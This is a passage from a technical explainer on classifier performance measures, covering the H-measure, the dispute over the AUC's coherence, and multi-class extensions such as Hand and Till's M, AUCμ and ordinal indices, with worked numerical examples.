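To compute H, the software draws straight lines over any dips in the ROC curve, because a cut-off inside a dip is not the best choice for any $c$. The result is called the convex hull. Each straight piece of the hull joins two neighbouring cut-offs and gives the value of $c$ at which they are equally good. Between two consecutive values, a single cut-off is best, so the software averages its loss over that range and adds up the results for all the ranges.

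For the 1,000 people, the changeovers are at 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50. Below 0.05 it is best to flag everyone, from 0.05 to 0.20 the top two groups, from 0.20 to 0.50 only the top group, and above 0.50 no one. The average loss is 58.4 per 1,000 people, compared with 67.4 for a useless model, so H is 0.134.

The default weights have since changed. Researchers studying very rare events, one with a base rate of 0.00032, told Hand that symmetric weights did not suit them. If both errors are about equally bad and the event is that rare, a model that flags no one has a very small expected loss. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, give the example of card fraud, where checking a legitimate payment may take only a phone call and missing a fraudulent one may cost thousands of dollars. They proposed a Beta$(1+b,\,2-b)$ distribution, which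 peaks at $c = b$. At a base rate of 14%, this gives the most weight to the judgement that a missed case is about six times as bad as a false alarm. Researchers with their own estimate of how bad each error is can move the peak there, and make the distribution narrower if they are confident.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos write that the new default matches the old one when the base rate is one half, but their formula gives Beta(1.5, 1.5) there instead of Beta(2,2). H values computed with the old and new defaults are therefore not strictly comparable, even for balanced data.

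### Why H does not fall when the scores are halved

The calculation uses only the base rate and the ROC curve, and a change that preserves the ranking alters neither, so H is still 0.134 after the halving. When $c$ is between 0.05 and 0.20, for example, the best cut-off moves from a score of 20% to 10% and flags the same 400 people. Models P and Q, which ranked ten people perfectly but gave them the wrong probabilities, both have an H of 1, while Model R, the only calibrated one of the three, has an H of 0.

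H therefore measures how well decisions would turn out if people always knew the best cut-off for the costs they faced. A doctor who treats everyone with a stated risk above 20% doesn't know that cut-off. *The H-Measure and Other Scalar Classification Performance Metrics*, an R package by Anagnostopoulos and Hand (2019), lists H among the measures "derived from the ROC curve".

A later paper seems to contradict this. In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) ask whether H is strictly proper. A score for probability forecasts is proper if its expected loss is lowest when the stated probability is the true one, and strictly proper if no other stated probability does as well. A strictly proper score would have to change when the probabilities are halved. They answer that the question does not really apply to H itself, which is an average over many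 people, but that the score underlying it is strictly proper.

Their proof takes a group with a stated probability $q$ and a true frequency $\eta$. If the decision-maker flags the group whenever $q$ is above $c$, the expected loss is

$$(1-\eta)\int_0^q c\,w(c)\,dc + \eta\int_q^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $q$ is $(q-\eta)\,w(q)$. For any positive weights, this is negative when $q$ is below $\eta$ and positive when $q$ is above it, so the loss is lowest at $q = \eta$.

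The proof is correct, but it puts the cut-off at $c$, which is best only if the scores are calibrated. The 2009 method instead finds the best cut-off from the outcomes. There are in effect two versions of H, and they agree only for calibrated models. With Beta(2,2) weights, both give 0.134 for the correct scores of the 1,000 people. Halving the scores leaves the version based on the ROC curve at 0.134 but lowers the version with the cut-off at $c$ to 0.058.

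Hand and Anagnostopoulos also suggest estimating H by counting the people in each class who score below $c$, which gives the face-value version. Someone who reads that H is strictly proper and then computes it from the ROC curve could wrongly conclude that a high value shows good calibration.

The AUC cannot be strictly proper, because every rank-preserving change to the true probabilities gives the same AUC. Byrne (2016), in *A note on the use of empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, found that it is not always proper either. Someone forecasting a particular set of yes-or-no events can sometimes raise the expected AUC by stating something other than the true probabilities.

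### Is the AUC really incoherent?

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's mathematics but reject the assumption that people always use the best cut-off. They consider it too optimistic because users may never look at an ROC curve, and the best cut-off in one dataset may not be best in the next.

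They suppose instead that the user picks a case at random and takes its score as the cut-off, and that every value of $c$ is equally likely. The expected loss is then

$$2b(1-b)(1-\text{AUC}) + \frac{b^2+(1-b)^2}{2}$$

on a scale where the two costs add up to 2, so that equal costs give the ordinary error rate. The costs have the same weights for every model, and a higher AUC always means a lower loss. Hand's charge of incoherence does not apply to this reading.

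However, it describes an odd way to use a model. For the 1,000 people, the expected loss is 0.437. Even a perfect ranking would have an expected loss of 0.380, because most randomly chosen cut-offs are bad, while flagging no one would give a loss of only 0.14.

Flach and colleagues also point out that H is closely related to an older measure, the area under the cost curve, which averages the lowest loss with equal weights. They think Hand's Beta distribution is at least as arbitrary as equal weights. The older measure does not depend on the base rate, and they see no need for H to do so. Hand's answer on the base rate is convincing for a model meant for one population, because the number of false alarms depends on how many people do not have the event.

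Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, replied that the incoherence is unrelated to costs. They assume that every score is the true probability of the event. If the cut-off is drawn from the model's own scores, the expected share of correct decisions is $b^2/2 + (1-b)^2/2 + 2b(1-b)\,\text{AUC}$. For the 1,000 people this is 0.563, which is 1 minus the loss of 0.437.

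The two sides therefore average over the same cut-offs but disagree about what those cut-offs mean. Flach and colleagues see drawing a cut-off from the scores as picking a random case, which treats all models alike. Hand and Anagnostopoulos see it as expressing a belief about which probability people will use as a threshold, and it makes no sense to expect a threshold of 0.9 with one kind of model and not with another.

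They concede that the AUC is coherent for screening, when a service can investigate only a fixed share of people or transactions. The cut-off then has to differ between models, because it depends on everyone else's score. But if the share is unknown, using the AUC amounts to treating all shares as equally likely, from hardly anyone to almost everyone. They write that the AUC is "coherent, but would appear to be inappropriate" for this purpose. This objection seems right to me for most screening services, since few would consider investigating 90% of the population. It does not affect the AUC as a plain measure of ranking.

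### The right measure depends on how people set cut-offs

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, connect this dispute to calibration. Calculating a model's expected loss requires specifying how likely each cost ratio is and how the user turns costs into a cut-off. With the base rate fixed and all values of $c$ equally likely, they work out which measure equals or determines the expected loss under each rule for choosing the cut-off.

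The table applies their results to the 1,000 people, with the two costs again adding up to 2.

| How the user sets the cut-off | What gives the expected loss | Loss, correct scores | Loss, halved scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At $c$, taking scores at face value | Brier score | 0.102 | 0.111 |
| At the best place for $c$ | refinement loss | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| So as to flag a share $1-c$ of people | $b(1-b)(1-2\,\text{AUC}) + \tfrac{1}{3}$ | 0.270 | 0.270 |
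| So as to flag a random share of people | $b(1-b)(1-2\,\text{AUC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}$ | 0.437 | 0.437 |

Each result has its own conditions:

- The Brier score result requires scores between 0 and 1, but they need not be calibrated.
- Refinement loss is the part of the Brier score that remains after replacing each score with the observed frequency of the event. Here it comes from the convex hull of the ROC curve, so it depends only on ranking and the base rate.
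- The two AUC formulas assume that the user can flag any exact share of people, which with tied scores means choosing among them at random.
- The formula for a random share also holds for unequal weights on $c$, as long as $c$ averages one half. For other averages only the constant changes.

Miscalibration does not raise the loss under the last three rules. It raises the loss only for the doctor who reads the scores as true probabilities and treats at a stated risk of 20%. In this example that doctor's loss rises from 0.102 to 0.111, and neither the AUC nor the usual H-measure reflects the increase.

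If the user keeps one cut-off whatever the costs, and $c$ averages one half, the expected loss is the error rate at that cut-off. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared naive Bayes, a simple probability model, with a decision tree on the same data, under this rule and two of the others. Naive Bayes had the higher AUC, 0.791 against 0.671.

| Rule for the cut-off | Loss, naive Bayes | Loss, decision tree |
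|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At $c$, taking scores at face value | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Flag a share that depends on $c$ | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Naive Bayes ranked the cases better, but its probabilities were poor. It is the better choice for a service that decides how many cases to flag and works down the list, but not for anyone who acts on the probabilities as stated.

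## How did Hand and Till extend AUC to more than two classes?

Hand and Till (2001), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, extended the AUC to outcomes with three or more classes, such as several possible diagnoses. Their measure, known as M, is the average of the AUCs for every pair of classes.

### Why the ROC curve does not extend easily

For a yes-or-no event, a model needs to give only one probability per case, because the probability of no event is 1 minus the probability of the event. With more classes, it gives each case a probability vector, a list with one probability for each class, summing to 1. The table shows six invented patients whose illness turned out to be of low, medium or high severity. These classes are actual outcomes, not bands of a risk score.

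| Patient | Actual severity | Probability of low | Probability of medium | Probability of high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | low | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| V | low | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| W | medium | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| X | medium | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Y | high | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Z | high | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

An ROC curve needs a single ranking of the cases, but the probabilities of low, medium and high severity each give a different one. The probability of low severity ranks them U, X, V, W, Z, Y. The probability of medium severity ranks them W, Y, X, V, with U and Z tied for last.

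There is no single cut-off either. The usual rule assigns each case to the class with the largest probability. Everson and Fieldsend (2005), in *Multi-class ROC analysis from a multi-objective optimisation perspective*, point out that this is the best rule only if every kind of error is equally serious. Otherwise the best choice depends on the weight given to each kind. With $c$ classes there are $c(c-1)$ kinds of error, which means two for two classes, six for three and 90 for ten. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so a two-class problem has one ratio to vary, which traces out a curve, while a three-class problem has five.

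An evaluator could plot all six error rates and measure a volume instead of an area, but the volume is hard to interpret. A model that guesses assigns patients to low, medium and high risk in the same proportions whatever their true class, so its six error rates always add up to 2. Everson and Fieldsend calculated that only about 8% of the six-dimensional space has a lower total than this, whereas with two classes, half of the square is better than guessing.

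Edwards, Metz and Nishikawa (2005), in *The hypervolume under the ROC hypersurface of "Near-Guessing" and "Near-Perfect" observers*, counted only the points that guessing can reach. The shares called low and medium determine all six error rates, so these points form a two-dimensional surface with zero volume. A perfect model also has zero volume on their axes, so the measure does not distinguish the best model from a useless one. Foulle (2025), in *Mathematical Characterization of Better-than-Random Multiclass Models*, qualifies this result, because guessing models are only a small part of the boundary between models that beat chance and models that do not. Giudici, Schrader and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiclass ROC Curve*, write that the ROC curve still lacks a universally accepted multi-class counterpart. *Optimal Allocation and Volume under Surface* (2026) offers a new formula for the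 volume.

### Comparing classes two at a time

Hand and Till started from the pairwise interpretation of the AUC, which requires only two groups and a score to rank their members, and so avoided the geometry of the ROC curve.

For any two classes $i$ and $j$, Hand and Till define $A(i \mid j)$ as the probability that a random member of class $j$ has a lower estimated probability of belonging to class $i$ than a random member of class $i$ has. This is the ordinary AUC for cases in these two classes, with class $i$ as the event and class $j$ as the non-event.

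To compute it without listing every pair, rank the members of both classes together by their probability for class $i$, starting with the lowest. If $S_i$ is the sum of the ranks of the $n_i$ members of class $i$, and class $j$ has $n_j$ members, then

$$A(i \mid j) = \frac{S_i - n_i(n_i+1)/2}{n_i\,n_j}$$

The subtraction removes the part of each rank due to members of the same class. For low against medium, the four probabilities of low severity are 0.30, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70. The low-severity patients, V and U, have ranks 2 and 4, which sum to 6. Subtracting 3 and dividing by 4 gives $A(\text{low} \mid \text{medium}) = 0.75$. Only V and X are in the wrong order, because X had a medium illness but a higher probability of low severity than V.

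Reversing the roles gives a different answer, $A(\text{medium} \mid \text{low}) = 1$, because W and X both rank above U and V by the probability of medium severity. The two values could not differ with only two classes, where a higher probability for one class always means a lower probability for the other. With three, the remaining class can take a larger or smaller share. X has a higher probability than V of both low and medium severity. This is possible because the model gives X only a 10% chance of high severity and V a 20% chance.

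Hand and Till saw no reason to prefer either direction, since the names of the classes are arbitrary, so they average the two:

$$A(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[A(i \mid j) + A(j \mid i)\big]$$

M is the average of this figure over all $c(c-1)/2$ pairs of classes:

$$M = \frac{2}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i<j} A(i,j)$$

For the six patients:

| Pair of classes | Ranked by the first class's probability | Ranked by the second class's probability | Average |
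|---|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Low and high | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium and high | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |

M is therefore (0.875 + 1 + 0.875) / 3, or 0.917. If we pick two different classes at random, then a random member of each, and then one of the two classes at random, M is the chance that the model assigns that class a higher probability for its own member than for the other member.

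The highest-probability rule gets five of the six patients right. It puts X in the low class.

### Why they chose this measure

Hand and Till extended AUC mainly because, in their view, realistic costs for classification errors are hard to choose with two classes and usually impossible to choose with more. Many evaluators therefore treat all errors as equally costly, which Hand and Till say is rarely suitable. Their measure, M, doesn't require choosing costs, although Hand argued in 2009 that using the two-class AUC still involves a hidden choice of costs.

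Hand and Till also wanted a measure that does not depend on class sizes. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients like U, 100 like V, and still one each like W, X, Y and Z. The highest-probability rule classifies 203 of the 204 patients correctly. Its accuracy rises from 83% to 99.5% although the model has not improved, while M stays at 0.917.

Hand and Till compared classes in pairs partly to avoid having to assume class sizes. The class with the highest probability can change when the assumed class sizes change, so a measure based on picking that class requires the evaluator to choose the sizes first. Pairwise comparisons can also show that a model separates some classes well even if its overall accuracy is low. Hand and Till give the example of a diagnostic rule that often picks the wrong disease but reliably picks the right group of similar diseases. For the six patients, the pair averages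 show that the model separates low from high severity perfectly and has trouble only with the medium class.

M is also easy to interpret. With two classes, $A(i \mid j)$ and $A(j \mid i)$ are equal, so M is the ordinary AUC. If a model's vectors are unrelated to the true class, every pair of classes averages 0.5, so M does too, however many classes there are. By contrast, the accuracy of random guessing falls from 50% with two equally common classes to 10% with ten.

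Researchers sometimes confuse M with a different average, which compares each class with all the others combined. *Spatially resolved transcriptomics and graph-based deep learning improve accuracy*, a study of brain tumour diagnosis, cites Hand and Till for its method but describes this other calculation. *Learning with Multiclass AUC* (2021) proves that the two averages are equal when all classes are the same size. When sizes differ, the one-against-the-rest average gives little weight to a rare class and can hide a failure to separate it from another class. For the 204 patients, this average is 0.958, compared with 0.917 for M, because most of the patients compared with the medium class are low-severity ones, whom the model easily tells apart from it.

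Choosing between M and the one-against-the-rest average seldom changes which model ranks highest. In *An experimental comparison of performance measures for classification*, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Modroiu (2009) ran six learning algorithms on 30 data sets and correlated the rankings that different measures gave. The correlation between M and the one-against-the-rest average, with all classes weighted equally, rounded to 1.00. Half of the data sets had only two classes, where the measures are identical, but with a correlation that high, they can have disagreed only slightly on the rest.

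M also treats the classes as unordered, as Hand and Till state explicitly. Mixing up low and high severity therefore counts no more than mixing up low and medium. This suits unrelated diagnoses better than the severity levels of the six patients. The *TADPOLE Challenge* (2018), a competition to predict the course of Alzheimer's disease, used M to score forecasts of whether people would be cognitively normal, have mild cognitive impairment or have Alzheimer's. M is an imperfect fit there too, because those classes are ordered.

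### How M behaved in their tests

Hand and Till first studied M on artificial classes. Each class had scores that followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres of the curves were evenly spaced along a line, a distance $\mu$ apart. For two classes, M is then $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $c$ classes it is

$$M = \frac{2}{c(c-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{c-1}(c-k)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{k\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

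because $c-k$ pairs of classes are $k$ steps apart. With $\mu = 1$ and classes of equal size, their formulas give these values:

| Number of classes | M | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.760 | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.814 | 59% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.851 | 54% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.877 | 51% | 20% |

Adding a class at the end of the line lowers accuracy, because the model has one more class to choose from. M still rises, because the new class is far from most of the others and so adds several easy pairs to the average. An M of 0.85 for four classes therefore does not mean that neighbouring classes are easier to separate than in a two-class problem with an AUC of 0.76.

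This test leaves out the main difficulty of a multi-class problem, which is the lack of a single ranking of the cases. In the test, all the classes lie along one line, so there is a single ranking, and the two directions of each comparison always agree. The test shows that M behaves sensibly as the classes move apart, but it doesn't show how well averaging the two directions works when they disagree.

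Hand and Till then applied three classifiers to eight real data sets with between two and ten classes. The classifiers were logistic regression, a decision tree, and a nearest-neighbour rule based on the nine most similar cases. On four of the data sets, ranking the classifiers by M gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy.

| Data set | Classes | Order by M, best first | Order by accuracy, best first |
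|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2 | logistic, neighbours, tree | logistic, tree, neighbours |
| Car evaluation | 4 | neighbours, tree, logistic | logistic, neighbours, tree |
| Handwritten digits | 7 | logistic, neighbours, tree | neighbours, logistic, tree |
| Chromosomes | 10 | logistic, neighbours, tree | neighbours, logistic, tree |

On the car data, logistic regression was the best classifier by accuracy and the worst by M. The count of four excludes the iris flower data, where two classifiers tied on accuracy but differed on M. It includes the breast cancer data, which has only two classes, so there accuracy disagrees with the ordinary AUC.

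Hand and Till do not claim that M picked the better classifier in these cases. They say M and accuracy measure different aspects of performance and should not be treated as competing measures. For simplicity, they split each data set into training and test cases only once, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. Ferri and colleagues' larger study, which repeated five-fold cross-validation 20 times, supports the general point that the two measures differ. The average rank correlation between M and accuracy was 0.70, so they usually agreed on which models were better, but their rankings often differed in the details.

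### Uncertainty and the use of M

The margin of error for an estimate of M is harder to calculate than that for an AUC. Hanley and McNeil give a standard error for the two-class case, but in M the same patient appears in several of the terms. Patient U, for example, affects both directions of low against medium and both directions of low against high, so the errors in these four figures are correlated.

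Hand and Till therefore recommend the bootstrap. The evaluator draws cases at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is the same size as the old one, then recomputes M. The spread of M over many repetitions estimates its uncertainty. With the six patients, one case can change M a lot. If the model had given X a 45% chance of low severity and a 45% chance of medium severity, every pair would have been in the right order, and M would have been 1.

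M does not provide a rule for assigning a patient to a class, just as the AUC does not provide a cut-off. Everson and Fieldsend considered this a serious limitation. In their three-class example, the full set of best trade-offs between errors contained about 7,500 combinations of model settings and error costs, but eight settings were enough to reach the highest M they found. Someone who has to choose between particular error rates needs the full set.

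Hand and Till also count it as an advantage that M, like the AUC, depends only on the order of the scores. M therefore works for classifiers whose scores are not probabilities, but it cannot show whether predicted probabilities are accurate.

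## Can any multi-class AUC notice bad probabilities?

M cannot detect bad probabilities because, like the two-class AUC, it uses only their order. Most other multi-class versions have the same fault. A few do depend on the size of the probabilities, but they can still give a model with worse probabilities an equal or higher value.

### A perfect M with most answers wrong

For each class, M compares different patients' probabilities for that class. It never compares a patient's probability of low severity with their probability of high severity. Applying a different rank-preserving change to each class's probabilities would therefore leave M unchanged.

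In the table, each vector lists the probabilities of low, medium and high severity, in that order. Everyone with the same actual severity gets the same vector.

| Actual severity | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) |
| Medium | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.35, 0.15) |
| High | (0.20, 0.10, 0.70) | (0.50, 0.15, 0.35) |

For low severity, the change raises 0.20 to 0.50 and leaves 0.60 as it is. For the other two classes, it raises 0.10 to 0.15, lowers 0.70 to 0.35 and leaves 0.20 as it is. Each person's probabilities still sum to 1, and M is 1 for both models. If each person is assigned to the class with the highest probability, the original model classifies everyone correctly, but the changed model puts everyone in the low class. If the classes are equally common, accuracy falls from 100% to 33%.

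An M of 1 does guarantee that the predicted classes can be corrected. For each class, some cut-off on its probability separates its members from everyone else, so the user can take each person's probabilities, subtract each class's cut-off, and pick the class with the largest result. For the changed model, cut-offs of 0.55 for low severity and 0.275 for the other two would work. But the user can't work out the cut-offs from M, just as they can't work out a single cut-off from an AUC of 1.

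*Towards Decision-Friendly AUC* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives a smaller example with two classes. A case from class 1 gets scores of (0.9, 0.1) and a case from class 2 gets (0.8, 0.2), so the ranking is perfect, but the highest-probability rule puts both in class 1. Adding 0.7 to the second class's score corrects this. The researchers recommend training a model to rank well and then searching for such additions. The adjusted scores are good for choosing a class, but they are no longer probabilities, since the second case's scores are now 0.8 and 0.9, which sum to 1.7.

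### Every answer right and a low M

The opposite failure also occurs. Suppose there are three classes, and every case has the vector shown for its class:

| Actual class | Probability of class 1 | Probability of class 2 | Probability of class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |

Assigning each case to its most probable class makes no mistakes. But members of class 1 have lower predicted probabilities of class 1 than members of the other classes do, so the two comparisons that use those probabilities score 0. The other four score 1, so M is 4/6, or 0.67.

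With three classes, a probability of 0.40 can be the largest in one vector while 0.45 is only the second largest in another. This cannot happen with two classes, because the larger probability is always above 0.5 and the smaller one always below it.

Whether the low M is unfair depends on how people use the model. If a doctor picks the most likely diagnosis for each patient, M understates how well the model works. If a clinic has places for only a few patients with disease 1 and takes those with the highest predicted probability of it, the clinic will choose the wrong people, and the low M is justified.

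### AUCμ

Kleiman and Page (2019) proposed AUCμ, which avoids this mismatch. Like M, it takes the classes two at a time, but it ranks the members of classes $i$ and $j$ by $p_i - p_j$, the difference between the predicted probabilities of the two classes. It then averages the resulting AUCs over all pairs of classes.

If the highest-probability rule makes no mistakes, every member of class $i$ has a positive gap and every member of class $j$ has a negative one, so AUCμ is 1, as it is in the example above. For the six patients with illnesses of low, medium or high severity, whose M was 0.917, AUCμ is 0.958. The only imperfect comparison is a tie between V and X, who both have a gap of 0.20 between low and medium.

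Gao and colleagues also point out that adding the same number to all of one case's scores never changes which class scores highest, but it can change M. In their example, this lowers M from 0.67 to 0.5 and leaves AUCμ at 1. The argument applies to raw scores but has less force for probability vectors, which must sum to 1 and so cannot be shifted this way.

AUCμ does not solve the first problem. It is also 1 for the changed model that puts everyone in the low class, because patients with low severity still have a larger gap between their low and medium probabilities than patients with medium severity do. The same holds for the other pairs of classes.

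A model can raise its expected AUCμ by reporting false probabilities. Suppose one patient's true probabilities for three diseases are (0.10, 0.01, 0.89) and another's are (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). If one of them turns out to have disease 1 and the other disease 2, the first patient is six times as likely to be the one with disease 1, since 0.10 × 0.30 is six times 0.50 × 0.01. But AUCμ ranks the two patients by the probability of disease 1 minus the probability of disease 2, which is 0.09 for the first patient and 0.20 for the second, so the more likely outcome counts as an error. Falsely reporting (0.40, 0.01, 0.59) for the first patient would raise that patient's difference to 0.39 and give the model a higher expected AUCμ on these two patients.

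This happens because AUCμ uses differences between probabilities. Gao and colleagues prove that ranking cases by the *ratio* of the two true probabilities gives the best possible AUCμ. A model can rank cases this way by using the logarithms of its probabilities as scores, because the difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the probabilities.

### Other measures for unordered classes

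The simplest alternative is the one-against-the-rest average, which Wang and Carvalho (2024), in *Multiclass ROC*, trace to Provost and Domingos. *Learning with Multiclass AUC* proves that this average weights the comparison of class $i$ with class $j$ by $p_j/(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of cases in those classes. The average therefore depends on class sizes, although Wang and Carvalho describe it as unaffected by them.

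The paper illustrates this with two models and three classes that hold 50%, 45% and 5% of cases. The first model's probabilities for class 1 cannot separate class 1 from the rare class 3, so that comparison has an AUC of 0.5. The second model's comparison of class 1 with class 2 has an AUC of 0.8. All other comparisons are perfect for both models. The one-against-the-rest average is higher for the first model, at 0.983 against 0.940 by the paper's formula (the paper prints 0.933). M is higher for the second model, at 0.967 against 0.917. M is the better guide if the rare class matters as much as the common ones.

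The changed model puts everyone in the low class, and neither average detects this fault. M is 1 for this model, and the one-against-the-rest average is 1 exactly when M is 1.

Another method pools the probabilities from all the classes and draws a single ROC curve. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) distinguishes this from a weighted average of the class AUCs, which can also be called "micro-AUC". The pooled version compares probabilities across classes, so stretching one class's probabilities changes the result. It falls to 0.778 for the changed model, because the 0.35 that the model gives medium and high severity when they are correct is lower than the 0.50 it gives low severity when that is wrong.

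However, the pooled AUC has a serious fault of its own. It can be well above 0.5 even when a model gives everyone the same probabilities, equal to the overall share of each class. With shares of 50%, 45% and 5%, it is 0.725, although the model does not distinguish between any two cases.

Some measures compare more than two cases at a time. Van Calster, Van Belle and colleagues (2012) proposed one, the polytomous discrimination index, in *Extending the c-statistic to nominal polytomous outcomes*. It takes every possible set containing one case from each class. For each class, it checks whether the case from that class has the highest predicted probability of that class in the set. With three classes, each success earns a third of a point, and the index is the average score over all sets.

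The six patients form eight such sets. The low-severity patient has the highest probability of low severity in six of them. The corresponding counts for medium and high severity are six and eight. The index is therefore (6/8 + 6/8 + 1)/3, or 0.833. This is not directly comparable with an M of 0.917, because guessing would give 1/3 on this index and 1/2 on M.

The index is stricter than M because it compares a case with cases from all the other classes at once, and the case must have the highest predicted probability of its own class. Van Calster, Van Belle and colleagues prefer it for that reason, and they demonstrated it on ovarian tumours classed as benign, borderline, primary invasive or metastatic. But it still only compares probabilities of the same class with each other, and it is 1 for the changed model.

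Van Calster, Vergouwe and colleagues (2012) recommend starting with a plot and an overall figure such as this index, then looking at pairs of classes if the overall figure suggests the model is useful. For the pairs, they recommend ranking by conditional risk, $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$, which is the probability of class $i$ for someone known to be in one of the two classes. Conditional risk depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it avoids AUCμ's fault. With this method, all three pairs of classes have an AUC of 1 for the six patients. Patient X's conditional risk of low rather than medium severity is 0.61, just below patient V's 0.63, although the highest-probability rule puts X in the wrong class.

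### When the classes have an order

M ignores the order of the classes, which matters when comparing these two models. Everyone in a class again gets the same vector:

| Actual severity | Model that confuses neighbours | Model that confuses extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) |
| Medium | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) |
| High | (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) |

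Each model fails to separate one pair of classes and separates the other two pairs perfectly, so M is 0.833 for both. But a doctor relying on the second model could send a severely ill patient home.

Measures for ordered outcomes need a single score per case. One choice is the expected severity, which is the average of low = 1, medium = 2 and high = 3, weighted by their predicted probabilities. A good model should give higher expected severities to patients with more severe illnesses.

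The volume under the ROC surface is the strictest way to check this. Mossman introduced a three-class surface in 1999, and Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Salido studied the volume for more classes in 2003. For ordered classes, the volume is the share of sets containing one case from each class that the model puts in the right order. For the six patients it is 6/8, or 0.75, because the model misorders the two sets that contain both V and X. It gives V an expected severity of 1.7 and X an expected severity of 1.55.

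Random guessing puts three classes in the right order one time in six, four classes one time in 24, and five classes one time in 120, so a volume of 0.3 is much closer to chance with three classes than with five. The volume can also be slow to compute. According to *Learning with Multiclass AUC*, the time in the general case grows with the number of cases raised to half the number of classes. With 1,000 cases and ten classes, that is a quadrillion steps. *Optimal Allocation and Volume under Surface* gives another way to calculate the volume and a method for estimating its uncertainty.

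The C index uses pairs instead of sets, and is the share of pairs from different classes that the model orders correctly, with ties counting half. Common classes contribute more pairs, so class sizes affect the result. The index is 0.917 for the six patients. In the clinic with 100 patients like U, 100 like V and one each of the others, it falls to 0.876 because half of the pairs now compare low with medium.

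In *Discrimination ability of prediction models for ordinal outcomes* (2012), Van Calster, Van Belle and colleagues propose an ordinal C index that avoids this by giving each set partial credit for being close to the right order. They show that the index equals the unweighted average of the AUCs for each pair of classes, so it stays at 0.917 in the larger clinic.

Neither C index gives a larger penalty for reversing low and high than for reversing low and medium, though. Gneiting and Walz designed their coefficient of predictive ability (CPA) to do this. If $A_{ij}$ is the share of pairs from classes $i$ and $j$ in the right order, and those classes have $n_i$ and $n_j$ members, then

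$$\text{CPA} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(j-i)\,n_i n_j\,A_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}(j-i)\,n_i n_j}$$

A pair of classes two steps apart therefore counts twice as much as a pair of neighbouring classes. For the six patients, CPA is (3 + 2 × 4 + 4)/16, or 0.938.

CPA is also an average of ordinary AUCs. Gneiting and Walz turn the ordered outcome into a series of yes-or-no events, such as "medium or worse" and "high". They draw an ROC curve for each event and show the curves in sequence as an "ROC movie". For the six patients, the two AUCs are 0.875 and 1, and CPA weights them equally. The weights depend only on the outcomes, so they are the same for every model.

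If the classes are equally common, CPA is 0.875 for the model that confuses neighbours but only 0.5 for the model that confuses extremes, because the second model gives every patient an expected severity of exactly 2. The first model should score higher, but 0.5 understates the second model's ability, since it identifies every patient with a medium illness. CPA misses this because the expected severity reduces three probabilities to one number.

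CPA does not measure the accuracy of the scores either. Adding one to everyone's expected severity would leave CPA unchanged. Gneiting and Walz describe both CPA and the AUC as measures of *potential* predictive ability.

Gneiting and Walz compared several methods of predicting the temperature about 1.5 km above the ground three days ahead. Near the equator, all the methods had small errors in degrees but a low CPA. Temperatures there change so little from day to day that forecasts are easily close to the true value but often put the days in the wrong order. They recommend reporting a rank-based measure together with one that depends on the size of the errors, and for yes-or-no events they pair the AUC with the Brier score.

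### New multi-class ROC curves

Averages such as M produce a number but no curve. Wang and Carvalho start from the same pairwise comparisons as Hand and Till, and record the true and false positive rates for each comparison at a series of thresholds. They then reduce these to one typical pair of rates per threshold, which gives a single curve and an area under it. Users can give more weight to the errors they consider worse. The thresholds are quantiles of the model's own probabilities, so stretching one class's probabilities moves the thresholds with them and leaves the rates essentially the same.

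In 2025, Giudici and colleagues proposed a multi-class ROC curve that combines the curves for each class against the rest. It takes a weighted combination of their true and false positive rates, with weights from a multidimensional version of the Gini index, a measure of inequality. In their applications, a class's weight is proportional to the mean of the model's probabilities for it divided by their standard deviation. This formula assumes that the probabilities for different classes are uncorrelated, which cannot be exactly right when they sum to 1.

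They tested four models on 1,803 small and medium-sized companies, each with one of nine credit ratings.

| Model | Area under the new curve | Average of the class AUCs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Bagging | 0.44 | 0.83 |

The new measure ranks the decision tree first, while the ordinary average ranks it joint last. Giudici and colleagues consider the wider spread of values an advantage and call the measure more prudent. They suggest it reduces the danger of using overconfident models. However, they report only AUCs, so their results cannot show whether the decision tree's probabilities were any better.

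The method takes its weights from each model's own predictions, so it applies different weights to two models on the same data. This problem is close to Hand's objection to the two-class AUC. The method also treats credit ratings as unordered, although they are ordered.

### How the measures compare

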